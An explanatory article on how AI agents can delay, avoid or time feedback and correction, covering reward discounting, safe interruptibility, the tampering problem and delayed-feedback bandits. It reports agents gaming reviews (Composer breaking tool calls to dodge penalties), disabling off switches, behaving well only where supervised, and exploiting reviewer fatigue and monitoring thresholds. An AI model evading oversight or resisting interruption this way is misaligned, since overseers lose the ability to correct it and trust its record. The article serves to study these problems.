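# Agents that can influence when they receive feedback

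## What it means for an agent to influence when it is corrected

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. People steer agents with feedback, which is any judgement of an agent's behaviour, such as a reward, rating or rejection, that reaches the agent or the process that trains it. A correction is feedback, or a direct intervention such as an override or a stop, that changes what the agent does. An agent's actions often determine when someone checks its work, and sometimes whether anyone does, although much of the theory assumes that the agent cannot influence when feedback and corrections arrive.

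Suppose an agent answers customer-support tickets, and a reviewer (a person or an automated system) judges each ticket only after the agent marks it closed. On Monday, the agent drafts a reply to a customer who wants a refund that may or may not fall within the company's rules. If it closes the ticket immediately, the reviewer sees it on Tuesday. If it first asks the customer for an order number, the review happens later in the week. If it sets the ticket to "waiting for customer" and never returns to it, no review happens. These choices affect when or whether the review happens, without changing the reviewer's standards or hiding anything in the reply.

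Commercial ticket systems work much like this. By default, Zendesk's support software sends the customer a survey 24 hours after someone marks the ticket solved, according to the company's help page *How to send satisfaction surveys when tickets get solved*. Zendesk also charges for its AI agents by the resolved request. For one kind of automatic reply, it counts a request as resolved after 72 hours with no further message from the customer or the staff, whether the customer's problem went away or the customer gave up.

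### The approval gate and the monitoring threshold

In a ticket queue, review comes after the work, whereas an approval gate makes an action wait until a reviewer allows it. For example, a coding agent might propose a command that deletes old files, which runs only if the developer approves it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes such gates as the de facto safety measure across agent frameworks. The agent's behaviour, rather than the developer, determines when requests appear, since the agent can reach the risky step now or an hour from now, and can ask once for a whole plan or separately for each command.

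When an agent asks for approval seems to affect how often users reject what it proposes. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some of the difference must arise because most single commands are routine and safe, so the two figures alone do not measure inattention.

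A monitoring threshold is a level of risk, cost or suspicion above which behaviour goes to review. Suppose a company has a person review every refund above 200 euros. A support agent with a 300-euro refund to make can issue it all at once, which triggers a review, or avoid review by issuing 150 euros now and 150 next week. Claude Code's automatic mode has a different kind of threshold. A classifier checks each action, and after it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user for approval. Only the agent's own attempts add to the count, so the agent's conduct determines when a person is involved again.

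### Four effects on timing

In all three settings, an agent can make feedback come earlier or later, prevent it, or change the state the reviewer is in when it comes.

An agent that brings feedback forward often looks well behaved. It usually does this by escalating, which means handing a decision to a person instead of acting on it, so it gets a judgement before any damage is possible. An agent can also be selective about which feedback it brings forward. For example, a support agent that closes its easiest tickets within minutes gets praised for them before the weekly figures go out.

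Composer, Cursor's coding model, learned both to postpone and to prevent negative feedback. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company serves a version of the model to customers, converts their responses into rewards, and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and the model learned to put off risky ones by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. They write that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Composer learned to prevent negative feedback because Cursor used to discard any example containing an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. The model began issuing invalid calls on tasks where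 it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Cursor now counts those examples as failures. This is a company's short account of its own product, without a controlled comparison, but the model is in daily use and the mechanism in both cases is easy to follow.

A reviewer's condition is also part of timing, because a reviewer may approve a command late in a session that they would have blocked earlier. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An agent can make a reviewer less vigilant by asking often, or it can act when the reviewer is already less vigilant. *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource, so a guard (software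 that selects actions for human approval) that sends a person five actions a day gets far more attention for each one than a guard that sends five hundred. The paper's results come from modelling, not from studies of people.

Whether a reviewer catches an error may also depend on what they have just seen. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people supervised an agent whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, an error with no outward sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects when the defective task came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. If the pattern holds, a single correct task is enough to undo most of the extra vigilance that follows a visible failure.

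### Moving a judgement and altering it

An agent can influence when it is corrected without changing the correction itself. For example, an agent that leaves a ticket open delays the reviewer's judgement, but the reviewer may eventually reach the same judgement anyway. This differs from influencing the content of the judgement, which an agent does when it flatters a reviewer or writes a report that conceals a fault.

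The separation is not clean, for two reasons. The tired reviewer gives the later verdict with less care, and an agent can choose which reviews to delay. Suppose an agent handles ten tickets in a week, seven well and three badly, and closes only the seven. On Friday the record shows seven favourable reviews. Each is accurate, but the record gives a success rate of 100% when the true rate is 70%. The error disappears once the other three tickets close, but by then someone may have used Friday's figures to retrain the agent or give it more freedom.

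### Reward, return and discounting

Most of the formal work on this subject comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, and uses its terms. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward is a number that scores what happens at one step. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as handling a single ticket from arrival to closure. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor, gamma (γ), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less.

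return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the support agent earns 1 for a prompt first reply, 0 for looking up the order, and 2 when the customer rates the result. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62, compared with 3 without discounting. A discount factor closer to 1 makes the agent more patient. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also interpret the discount as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. Discounting shrinks penalties too, which is one reason an agent can increase its return by postponing them.

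### Being trained and being stopped

When a developer refuses a command at an approval gate, the command does not run, but the agent may not learn anything from the refusal. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and when a company deploys a model with fixed weights, refusals do not change them. The agent may take account of a refusal for the rest of the session, because the refusal is now part of the text it works from. The next session starts from the same weights, unless the company collects refusals and trains on them.

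*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the person "in the loop" of an agent system now does two jobs that developed separately. The user authorises consequential actions, and those approvals can also be used for further training. A hurried approval then does harm when the action goes ahead, and again if the training process treats the approval as a sign of good work.

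Interventions during training raise a subtler problem because the agent may learn to avoid them. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed agents whose supervisor sometimes replaces the chosen action with another. They found that whether an agent learns to avoid these overrides depends on its learning algorithm. Some methods, such as evolution strategies, search for the policy that collects the most total reward. They favour policies that avoid situations in which the supervisor would step in, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch beforehand. Q-learning values each action as if the agent will be free to take the best next one, so it settles on a policy that ignores the overrides.

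### Incentives without motives

An agent has an incentive to delay its review if delaying it would score higher under the agent's objective, whether or not the agent wants or intends the delay. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses incentives using diagrams in which arrows stand for causal influence. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to its score. In the ticket queue, the chain runs from closing the ticket to the date of the review, and from there to the reward. If the reviewer looks at every ticket on Friday regardless of its status, closing a ticket no longer affects the review date, so the agent has no incentive to control that date. This argument requires no knowledge of the model's internals. However, a complete chain shows only that an incentive is possible. Measurement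 is needed to find out how large the incentive is and whether training ever finds the behaviour.

Establishing an agent's motive requires different evidence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, from incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would gain from control over something. It proposes a behavioural test for intention: guarantee the outcome in question and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. For the support agent, this would mean fixing the review for Friday whatever the agent does. If the agent still asks customers for order numbers, it was not asking in order to postpone the review. If it stops asking, postponement was at least part of the reason, in the thin sense of "reason" that the test can detect. The paper acknowledges that ascribing intent to AI systems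 is contentious, and its behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems.

In Cursor's account of Composer, Jackson and colleagues write that the model "figured out" that it could avoid negative rewards by "deliberately" breaking its tool calls. Their evidence is that training on a faulty reward made broken calls more common on hard tasks. This shows that the model had an incentive to break calls and learned to respond to it, but showing that it did so deliberately would take further evidence.

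An agent can also have a good reason to delay review. A support agent that does not know which order a customer means should ask, and the later review is then a side effect of better work. Everitt, Carey and colleagues say that a fact has value of information if observing it before the decision would raise the best score the agent can expect. An order number has value of information when the right refund depends on the order. Jackson and colleagues likewise want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Their complaint was that under the faulty reward the incentive to ask never reversed, however many questions Composer asked. Counting questions or days until closure is not enough by itself to distinguish useful caution from avoidance.

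### The tampering problem

Researchers at DeepMind have described these difficulties in general terms. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the tampering problem as how to design agents that pursue a given objective when the agent can influence every feedback mechanism that describes it. Feedback tampering means influencing the process that produces the feedback instead of doing the task better. Standard reinforcement learning excludes the problem by assuming that the reward the agent observes is always the true one. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) also distinguish the reward the designer intends from the reward the agent observes. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that is supposed to learn whether to gather rocks or diamonds gets more reward by changing its own reward function and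 then avoiding any correction to it.

Most examples in this literature involve feedback with the wrong value, but missing and late feedback fit the same framework fairly easily. In Kumar and colleagues' model, the agent receives some feedback at every step, possibly a corrupted version of what the supervisor sent. A blank in place of a bad rating can count as one such corruption.

Kumar and colleagues also concede that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers with its feedback mechanism from one that fails to preserve the conditions the mechanism needs. The ticket queue has the same ambiguity, since a ticket may stay open because the agent is avoiding a review or because nobody designed a rule for customers who stop replying. To address this, Kumar and colleagues measure how far the feedback departs from the truth and how well the agent does its real task,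 and compare both with a baseline design.

If all learning takes place on data collected before the agent acts, the agent has few or no opportunities to influence its feedback. But Kumar and colleagues expect real deployments to alternate between acting, collecting data and learning, as Cursor's five-hour cycle does, and this alternation restores those opportunities. They also expect tampering to be hardest to avoid where the agent has to handle parts of the feedback mechanism to do its job. Timing is often such a part. For example, a support agent has to decide when a ticket is finished, even if it never touches its customers' ratings.

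## Why postponing or avoiding correction can raise an agent's reward

Suppose the support agent has drafted a reply to a refund request, and the draft contains a mistake. If a review finds the mistake, the agent receives a penalty of 10. The agent can fix the draft now, which lowers its reward by 4 because of the extra work, or close the ticket as it is and take the penalty later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty at step 5 lowers the return by 10 × 0.99⁵ = 9.51. Fixing the draft lowers it by less than half as much, so the policy with the highest return fixes the draft.

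Now suppose the only change is that the agent can postpone the review, say by setting the ticket to "waiting for customer", which reduces its reward by 0.2. If the review then comes at step 100, the discounted penalty is 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 3.66, and postponing reduces the agent's reward by 3.86 in total. This is slightly less than 4, so the best policy now leaves the mistake in place.

The margin is small and depends on the discount factor. Each row below gives the total cost of each of the three choices, so the lowest number is best.

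| Discount factor | Repair now | Close with the mistake, review at step 5 | Postpone the review to step 100 | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 10.2 | Repair |
| 0.999 | 4 | 9.95 | 9.25 | Repair |
| 0.99 | 4 | 9.51 | 3.86 | Postpone |
| 0.9 | 4 | 5.90 | 0.20 | Postpone |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | Close with the mistake |

At γ = 0.99, postponing the review gives the agent more discounted reward than the repair only if the review moves to step 97 or later. The threshold is step 10 at γ = 0.9 and step 968 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1, the penalty subtracts 10 from the total reward whenever it comes, and postponing only adds a deduction of its own.

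At γ = 0, a penalty five steps away has no weight, so the agent has no reason to postpone the review or to make the repair. If the reviewer instead looked at the ticket in the same step as the agent closed it, the penalty would count in full. The agent would then have a reason to postpone, because delaying the review by one step would reduce the penalty's weight to zero, at a loss of 0.2 in reward.

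Designers sometimes choose a discount factor for reasons unrelated to timing. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small test worlds whose rules contain no discounting, but trained agents in them with a discount factor of 0.99 to keep value estimates from diverging. They describe this as an optimization trick. Discounting of this kind can give an agent a reason to postpone penalties even when the task itself gives none, unless the designer compensates, for example by making penalties grow the longer they are delayed.

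### When the episode ends before the review

Discounting shrinks a delayed penalty, but the agent avoids the penalty altogether if the episode ends first, because the return adds up only the rewards that arrive before the end. If the ticket's episode ends at step 80 and the review would have come at step 100, the agent loses only the 0.2 for postponing. This is true even at γ = 1, so eliminating discounting removes the gain from delaying the review but not the gain from avoiding it entirely.

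Delaying the review can raise the agent's reward even when the end of the episode is uncertain. Suppose the agent can move the review only as far as step 20, where the penalty counts for 8.18, and the episode has a 60% chance of ending before then. The expected loss is 0.4 × 8.18 + 0.2 = 3.47, which is again smaller than the loss from making the repair. A short delay can be worth more than a long one if it is more likely to move the review past the end of the episode.

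*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) cites an extreme case in which an agent learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing (Murphy, 2013).

An agent can also gain by ending an episode early. Leike and colleagues note that if being switched off means a return of 0 from then on, an agent is indifferent to the switch only when it expects a return of exactly 0 from continuing. It gains by preventing the shutdown if it expects more than 0, and by causing it if it expects less. A support agent that expects a large penalty and little reward would therefore gain by causing its own shutdown. One response is to train agents to be neutral about how long their episodes last.

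### Praise is worth bringing forward

For favourable feedback, the signs reverse, so the agent gains by receiving it sooner. A reward of 10 is worth 9.51 at step 5, 3.66 at step 100, and nothing if the episode ends first. The agent would give up as much as 5.85 in reward to receive it at step 5 instead of step 100. In a queue with both sound and flawed tickets, the best policy closes the sound ones quickly and leaves the flawed ones open, so Friday's record can end up with only favourable reviews.

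Discounting can also make an agent rush good work. Suppose the agent could close a ticket now and expect a reward of 8 at step 5, or first ask the customer a useful question and expect a reward of 9 at step 25. With a discount factor of 0.99, the quick reply is worth 7.61 and the better one 7.00, so the agent skips the question. If the agent expected a penalty instead, the same discount factor would favour delay.

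### Interruptions that leave no mark on learning

So far the correction has been a number added to the reward, but a supervisor can also replace the agent's action, as a developer does when refusing a command at an approval gate. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot then earns nothing for half of its outdoor trips, which gives it more incentive to stay indoors, although nobody meant to discourage outdoor work.

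They call an agent safely interruptible if the interruptions leave no lasting mark on what it learns. More exactly, suppose the interruptions were to stop after long training. The agent's own policy should then approach the best policy for the task as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In their model, the behaviour during training is a mixture:

executed policy = θI × (interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (agent's own policy)

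Here I is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is a cap that starts below 1 and rises towards 1. The cap is needed because an agent that is always interrupted at the same point never learns what lies beyond that point.

One of their proofs uses an example with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. If the agent moves to the second state and stays there, it earns 1 per step, for a total of 2. If a supervisor interrupts it there at least half the time, the same plan is worth at most 1.75. Staying in the first state, where nobody interrupts the agent, earns 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore stays in the first state, while a safely interruptible agent still prefers the second.

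Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Sarsa, a related algorithm that learns the value of the behaviour it actually carries out, is not safely interruptible, but they found a small change that makes it so. The definition of safe interruptibility concerns how well an agent performs and does not specify what happens to its incentives, as Everitt and colleagues later pointed out in their work on reward tampering. Langlois and Everitt studied these incentives and extended the Q-learning result to many more kinds of intervention.

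### The Modified-Action Markov Decision Process

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state-action pair, and a discount factor. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s. In this model, the agent always takes the action it chooses.

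Langlois and Everitt drop that assumption. Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds a component, P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent has policy π. If nobody intervenes, P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a | s). If a supervisor blocks large refunds, P_A assigns zero probability to them and divides the rest among the permitted actions.

P_A can depend on the whole policy, not just on the action the agent proposes. The model therefore covers a supervisor who first tests the policy in simulation, or who inspects a neural network's internal activity and lets the agent continue only if that activity looks acceptable. It also covers unintended changes, such as those caused by a robot's worn-out motor.

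An agent that loses reward through such changes can respond in two ways, and Langlois and Everitt define an incentive for each:

- An adversarial state incentive is an incentive to steer towards situations in which the supervisor intervenes less. A support agent that moves its refunds into a queue with lighter supervision would be responding to this incentive.
- An adversarial policy incentive is an incentive to shape the policy itself so that it triggers less intervention here and now. The agent might propose only actions that the supervisor lets through, or it might have a structure that looks interpretable to an overseer without being so.

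To find out which incentives are possible, one can draw the objective as a causal influence diagram and look for two chains from P_A to the same reward, one that runs through the choice of policy and one that bypasses it. The policy incentive is possible if the chains meet at the executed action before passing through any state, and the state incentive is possible if they meet at a later state or beyond.

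"Adversarial" describes the direction of the incentive, not how bad the result is. Often the simplest way to avoid an intervention is to stop doing whatever provokes it, and some designers rely on this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) penalises every intervention during training and proves that every optimal policy then avoids triggering one, provided the agent always has some alternative. This is a good result if the supervisor catches every dangerous action, but if it misses some, the same incentive also favours those.

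### Four objectives, and what each makes of a supervisor

Learning algorithms for Markov decision processes use several mathematical objectives that all lead to the same policies as long as nobody modifies the agent's actions. Langlois and Everitt showed that these objectives lead to different policies once somebody does.

Suppose a refund request can go through either of two queues. In the supervised queue, the agent scores 3 for paying at once and 2 for asking for a receipt first, but a supervisor replaces nine in ten immediate payments with a hold, which scores 0. Proposing an immediate payment there therefore earns 0.3 on average. In the unsupervised queue, the agent scores 2.5 whatever it does. For simplicity, rewards are not discounted.

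**Reward maximisation** means finding the policy with the highest expected return, with all the supervisor's interventions included. Under this objective, the agent chooses the unsupervised queue, because 2.5 is the most it can actually get. If that queue closes, the agent asks for a receipt and earns 2. The objective therefore allows both an incentive to avoid the supervisor and an incentive to shape the proposal so that the supervisor lets it through. Evolution strategies optimise this objective.

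**Bellman optimality** gives each action a value, Q, according to an equation that assumes the agent will take the best available action at the next step:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

R is the reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is an action available there, and E is the average over possible next states. P_A does not appear in the equation, so the solution is the best policy for a world without a supervisor, and it gives the agent neither incentive. In the example, an agent following this policy values the supervised queue at 3, goes there, and proposes the immediate payment every time, but earns 0.3.

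**Virtual policy value** replaces the best next action with the one that the agent's own policy would choose. It also omits P_A, and once the policy settles on the highest-valued actions, the solution is the same as for Bellman optimality.

**Empirical policy value** uses the next action that actually happens, after any intervention. An agent with this objective therefore correctly values the supervised queue at 0.3 and chooses the unsupervised one. But the objective assumes that nobody will replace the current action. If the unsupervised queue closes, the agent keeps proposing immediate payments because paying scores 3 and asking scores 2. The objective allows the state incentive but not the policy incentive, and it does not always have a solution.

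| Objective | What it assumes about the next action | Algorithm | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Nothing; it uses total reward only | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | The best one available | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | The one the policy would choose | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | The one that really happens | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

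Leike and colleagues had earlier attributed such differences to whether an algorithm learns from its own behaviour ("on-policy", like Sarsa) or can learn about one policy while following another ("off-policy", like Q-learning). Virtual Sarsa is an exception because it is on-policy but ignores interventions.

### Why Q-learning ignores interventions

Q-learning keeps a table with one value for each combination of state and action, and it updates one entry after every step. Suppose the agent proposes an immediate payment in the supervised queue and the supervisor puts the request on hold. The algorithm treats this step as a hold that scored 0, so it lowers the entry for "hold" and leaves the entry for "pay at once" unchanged. When a payment gets through, the algorithm receives a score of 3 and moves the "pay at once" entry towards 3.

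The intervention also doesn't change the value Q-learning approaches for the earlier choice between the queues. Q-learning updates that choice using the highest entry in the queue it leads to, which is 3, regardless of what the agent received there. Overrides change how often the algorithm corrects each entry, but not the value the entry approaches.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning converges in this way for any rule P_A, provided that every combination of state and action keeps occurring indefinitely. This condition would fail if the supervisor blocked every immediate payment. The agent would never observe one, so the entry for immediate payment would stay at its initial value. The usual remedy, occasional random actions, is not guaranteed to work, because the supervisor can override those too.

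### What the agents learned in experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small environment. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, then either completes it properly or exploits a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. In 10% of episodes, the agent is sent to the place it did not choose.

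After 10 million steps, each algorithm had reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs:

- Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and exploited the flaw everywhere. The supervisor kept catching them, and the payoffs give them an average of −2.6 per episode.
- Empirical Sarsa also exploited the flaw everywhere but chose the simulation, where no one stops it, for an average of 0.6.
- The evolution strategy chose reality, completed the task properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, for an average of 2.7. It needed far more training data than the others.

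An honest agent that chose reality and completed the task would average a reward of 1.8. The first three algorithms began with that policy because of how the program breaks ties, then learned one that earned less reward. Langlois and Everitt nevertheless argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are the preferable agents here, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward has a flaw. The evolution strategy earns the most reward and appears well behaved in exactly the situations the supervisor observes.

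Another experiment used a version of the off-switch environment by Leike and colleagues. The agent must go through a corridor to reach a goal worth 50, and it loses 1 for every step. At one point in the corridor, it has a 50% chance of being held there until the episode ends. It can take a longer route to press a button that disables this interruption. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not press the button, although some Virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth during training. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did press it.

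In the original experiment, Leike and colleagues trained two larger learners based on neural networks, Rainbow (a form of Q-learning) and A2C (a policy-gradient method), for a million steps each. A2C learned to disable the interruption, but Rainbow did not. To get this result, they had to make Rainbow learn from the action that the interruption forced on it rather than the one it had proposed. If a Q-learning algorithm records the proposed action instead, it treats the interruption as part of how the environment responds to that action and takes it into account like any other effect.

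### The limits of indifference

An agent that ignores interventions also ignores damage to itself. In another environment by Leike and colleagues, the agent can get a reward of 5 by drinking whisky on its way to gold worth 50. After drinking, it takes nine in ten of its actions at random and struggles to reach the gold. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow drank the whisky, but learned to walk around it when they replaced its update rule with Sarsa's. Langlois and Everitt found the same division in a smaller version, where the algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, while those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch.

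A supervisor's override and the effects of whisky are mathematically alike, since both make the executed action differ from the chosen one. A designer can sometimes separate them by choosing what to record. If the program records the executed action for overrides and the intended action for damage, a Q-learning agent ignores overrides and learns to avoid damage. This works only if the damage depends on the action the agent chooses at that moment and the designer knows in advance which changes are overrides and which are damage.

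The result is also sensitive to common refinements of Q-learning. Many versions speed up training by using the rewards from several successive steps in each update. Leike and colleagues switched this feature off in Rainbow because, with three-step updates, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The extra rewards come from what actually happened, including any interventions, so multi-step updates should also weaken an agent's indifference to its supervisor.

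The convergence theorems assume unlimited training and a separate table entry for every combination of state and action, and the experiments are small, with either three states or a grid of at most ten cells by ten. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a much more general result, that an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic, computable environment can be made safely interruptible. This is a good answer to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption, but no computer can run the idealised agent.

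For feedback timing, the most important limit is that the indifference applies only to replaced actions. Penalties and their timing still affect what Q-learning learns. In the flawed-ticket example from the start of this section, if γ = 0.99 and postponing reduces reward by 0.2, Q-learning will learn to postpone.

### What training by policy gradients resembles

Developers now train most language-model agents partly with policy-gradient methods, which sample outputs from the model, score them, and adjust the weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. It is not settled in theory which of the four objectives these methods resemble. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible, and Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of them to later work.

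The closest theorem comes from the control of data networks. Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2024), in *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization*, studied a neural network that routes data, with a reliable older method taking over whenever the queues grow too long. They derived the direction in which to adjust the weights to improve performance:

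gradient = E[(1 − I(s)) × Q(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

I(s) is 1 when the older method has taken over and 0 otherwise, so the steps under its control contribute nothing directly. But Q(s, a) is the long-run value of an action, including the effects of all later takeovers. Training therefore teaches the agent to avoid actions that lead to takeovers that lower its long-run reward, and to favour those that lead to takeovers that raise it. This is reward maximisation with a supervisor present, and it fits what A2C did with the off switch.

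The match depends on attributing actions correctly. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which deals with agents that a recovery policy sometimes rescues, shows that the gradient becomes biased if training treats the rescuer's actions as the agent's own. Langlois and Everitt show how much this kind of error can hurt performance. They gave several algorithms a choice of three options worth 1, 0 and −1, with a modification that made an option less likely to happen the more the policy favoured it. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst option and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, averaged −0.54, worse than Q-learning's −0.46.

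The way language-model training records actions probably favours reward maximisation, though this is inferred, not proved. When a coding agent asks to run a command and the developer refuses, the record contains the request as the model wrote it, followed by the refusal. Training then makes the request more or less likely according to the final score, which reflects the refusal and everything after it. Even Q-learning would take interventions into account if its record held the proposed action, as the record does here.

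There are exceptions. A policy gradient gives credit only to text inside the episodes it scores, so it would probably not find the evolution strategy's trick of behaving well in a separate simulation. Some training methods also change how the model generates text without correcting for the change. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) describes one such method and acknowledges that its updates only approximate those of the model's own policy.

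Postponement could spread during training with GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and training favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a difficult ticket. Two repair the mistake and score −4, four close the ticket with the mistake and score −10, and two delay the review until after scoring and score −0.2. The average is −6.05, so the repairs are 2.05 above it, the flawed closures are 3.95 below it, and the postponements are 5.85 above it. Training makes both repairs and postponements more likely, but it reinforces postponements almost three times as strongly. Discounting plays no part in this example, because each attempt receives a single score. Postponements have the advantage only because the review comes after the scoring, much as Composer's clarifying questions kept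 risky edits out of its reward.

How quickly a behaviour spreads depends on how common it already is. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each round of GRPO reinforces a behaviour in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its average advantage in score. Predictions based on this approach correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains in reward across 318 training runs. A form of postponement that appears in one attempt in a hundred would therefore spread slowly at first, and one that never appears would not be reinforced at all.

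Training can make a behaviour more common without rewarding it directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that training changes the average level of any fixed trait in a model's outputs by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies each output's probability. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. By the same reasoning, a model could learn to leave tickets open just because open tickets and good scores tend to occur together.

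A model trained this way need not have any notion of reward. However, some evidence suggests that training can also teach a model to follow its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and the later versions sided more with the grader. The experiment did not test how models respond to the timing of a grader's review. If the tendency extends to timing, a model could postpone review when it had the chance, even in a setting where training had never rewarded it for doing so.

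## How late and missing feedback misleads a learner

A learner that updates on whatever feedback has arrived so far can drift towards poorly checked behaviour, even when it gains nothing by avoiding checks.

Suppose the support agent has two ways of closing a ticket and has just closed 100 tickets each way. When it closes carefully, it asks the customer to confirm that the problem is gone. This works for 90 customers, and the other 10 complain at once, because the agent has just asked them. When it closes quickly, it sends a standard reply and moves on. This works for 60 customers, who send their thanks immediately. The other 40 notice only when the refund is missing from their next bank statement, and they complain after 30 days. On day 10, the record looks like this:

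| | Careful closing | Quick closing |
|---|---|---|
| Praise received | 90 | 60 |
| Complaints received | 10 | 0 |
| No feedback yet | 0 | 40 |
| Observed success rate | 90% | 100% |
| True success rate | 90% | 60% |

An agent that prefers the method with the higher observed rate will switch to quick closing, even though all the feedback it has received is accurate. It will do so even if it has no concept of a review or a review date. Deliberate postponement can raise an agent's reward, but this switch lowers the reward by 30 successes for every 100 tickets.

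The error corrects itself, but slowly. If the agent quickly closes the same number of tickets every day, the observed success rate doesn't fall to 90% until day 36 and is still 75% on day 60. Some systems would never correct the error. A company that retrains its agent on tickets closed in the past four weeks would never see a complaint about quick closing. A rule like Zendesk's, which can count 72 hours of silence as a resolution, would record all 40 failures as successes.

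### Delays that depend on the outcome

The simplest mathematical model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, a learner chooses one of K actions, called arms, and gets a reward between 0 and 1 from that arm's unknown distribution. Its regret is the difference between the reward it would expect from always choosing the best arm and the reward it expects from its actual choices. An arm's gap, Δ, is the difference between its mean reward and the best arm's. Quick closing has a gap of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Without delays, good algorithms keep regret down to roughly

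R = sum of log(T)/Δ over all the inferior arms

Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, added random delays to this model, including infinite ones, where the feedback never arrives. They proved one bound for delays that are independent of the reward and another for delays that may depend on it. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds are:

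independent delays: regret ≤ R/q + d(q), for whichever q makes this smallest

reward-dependent delays: regret ≤ R + log(K) × d(1 − Δmin/4)

Here d(q) is the number of rounds within which a fraction q of the feedback arrives, and Δmin is the smallest gap.

If delays are independent of the reward, the feedback that arrives early is a representative sample of all feedback, so the learner can learn without the rest. With q = 1/2, the bound is twice the ordinary regret plus the median delay. Lost feedback also does limited harm. If each piece arrives immediately with probability p and otherwise never arrives, the bound is R/p, so an agent that receives ratings for a random quarter of its tickets has at most about four times the ordinary regret.

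If delays depend on the reward, the early feedback may be all praise. The missing feedback can then reverse the ranking of two arms whenever its share is large compared with the gap between them. With a gap of 0.3, the second bound uses the delay by which 92.5% of the feedback has arrived. For quick closing, that delay is 30 days, although the median is zero. If the agent closes 10 tickets a day, the delay term rises from 0 to around 300 rounds. An agent that closed all 300 tickets quickly would lose 90 successes before the first complaint arrived.

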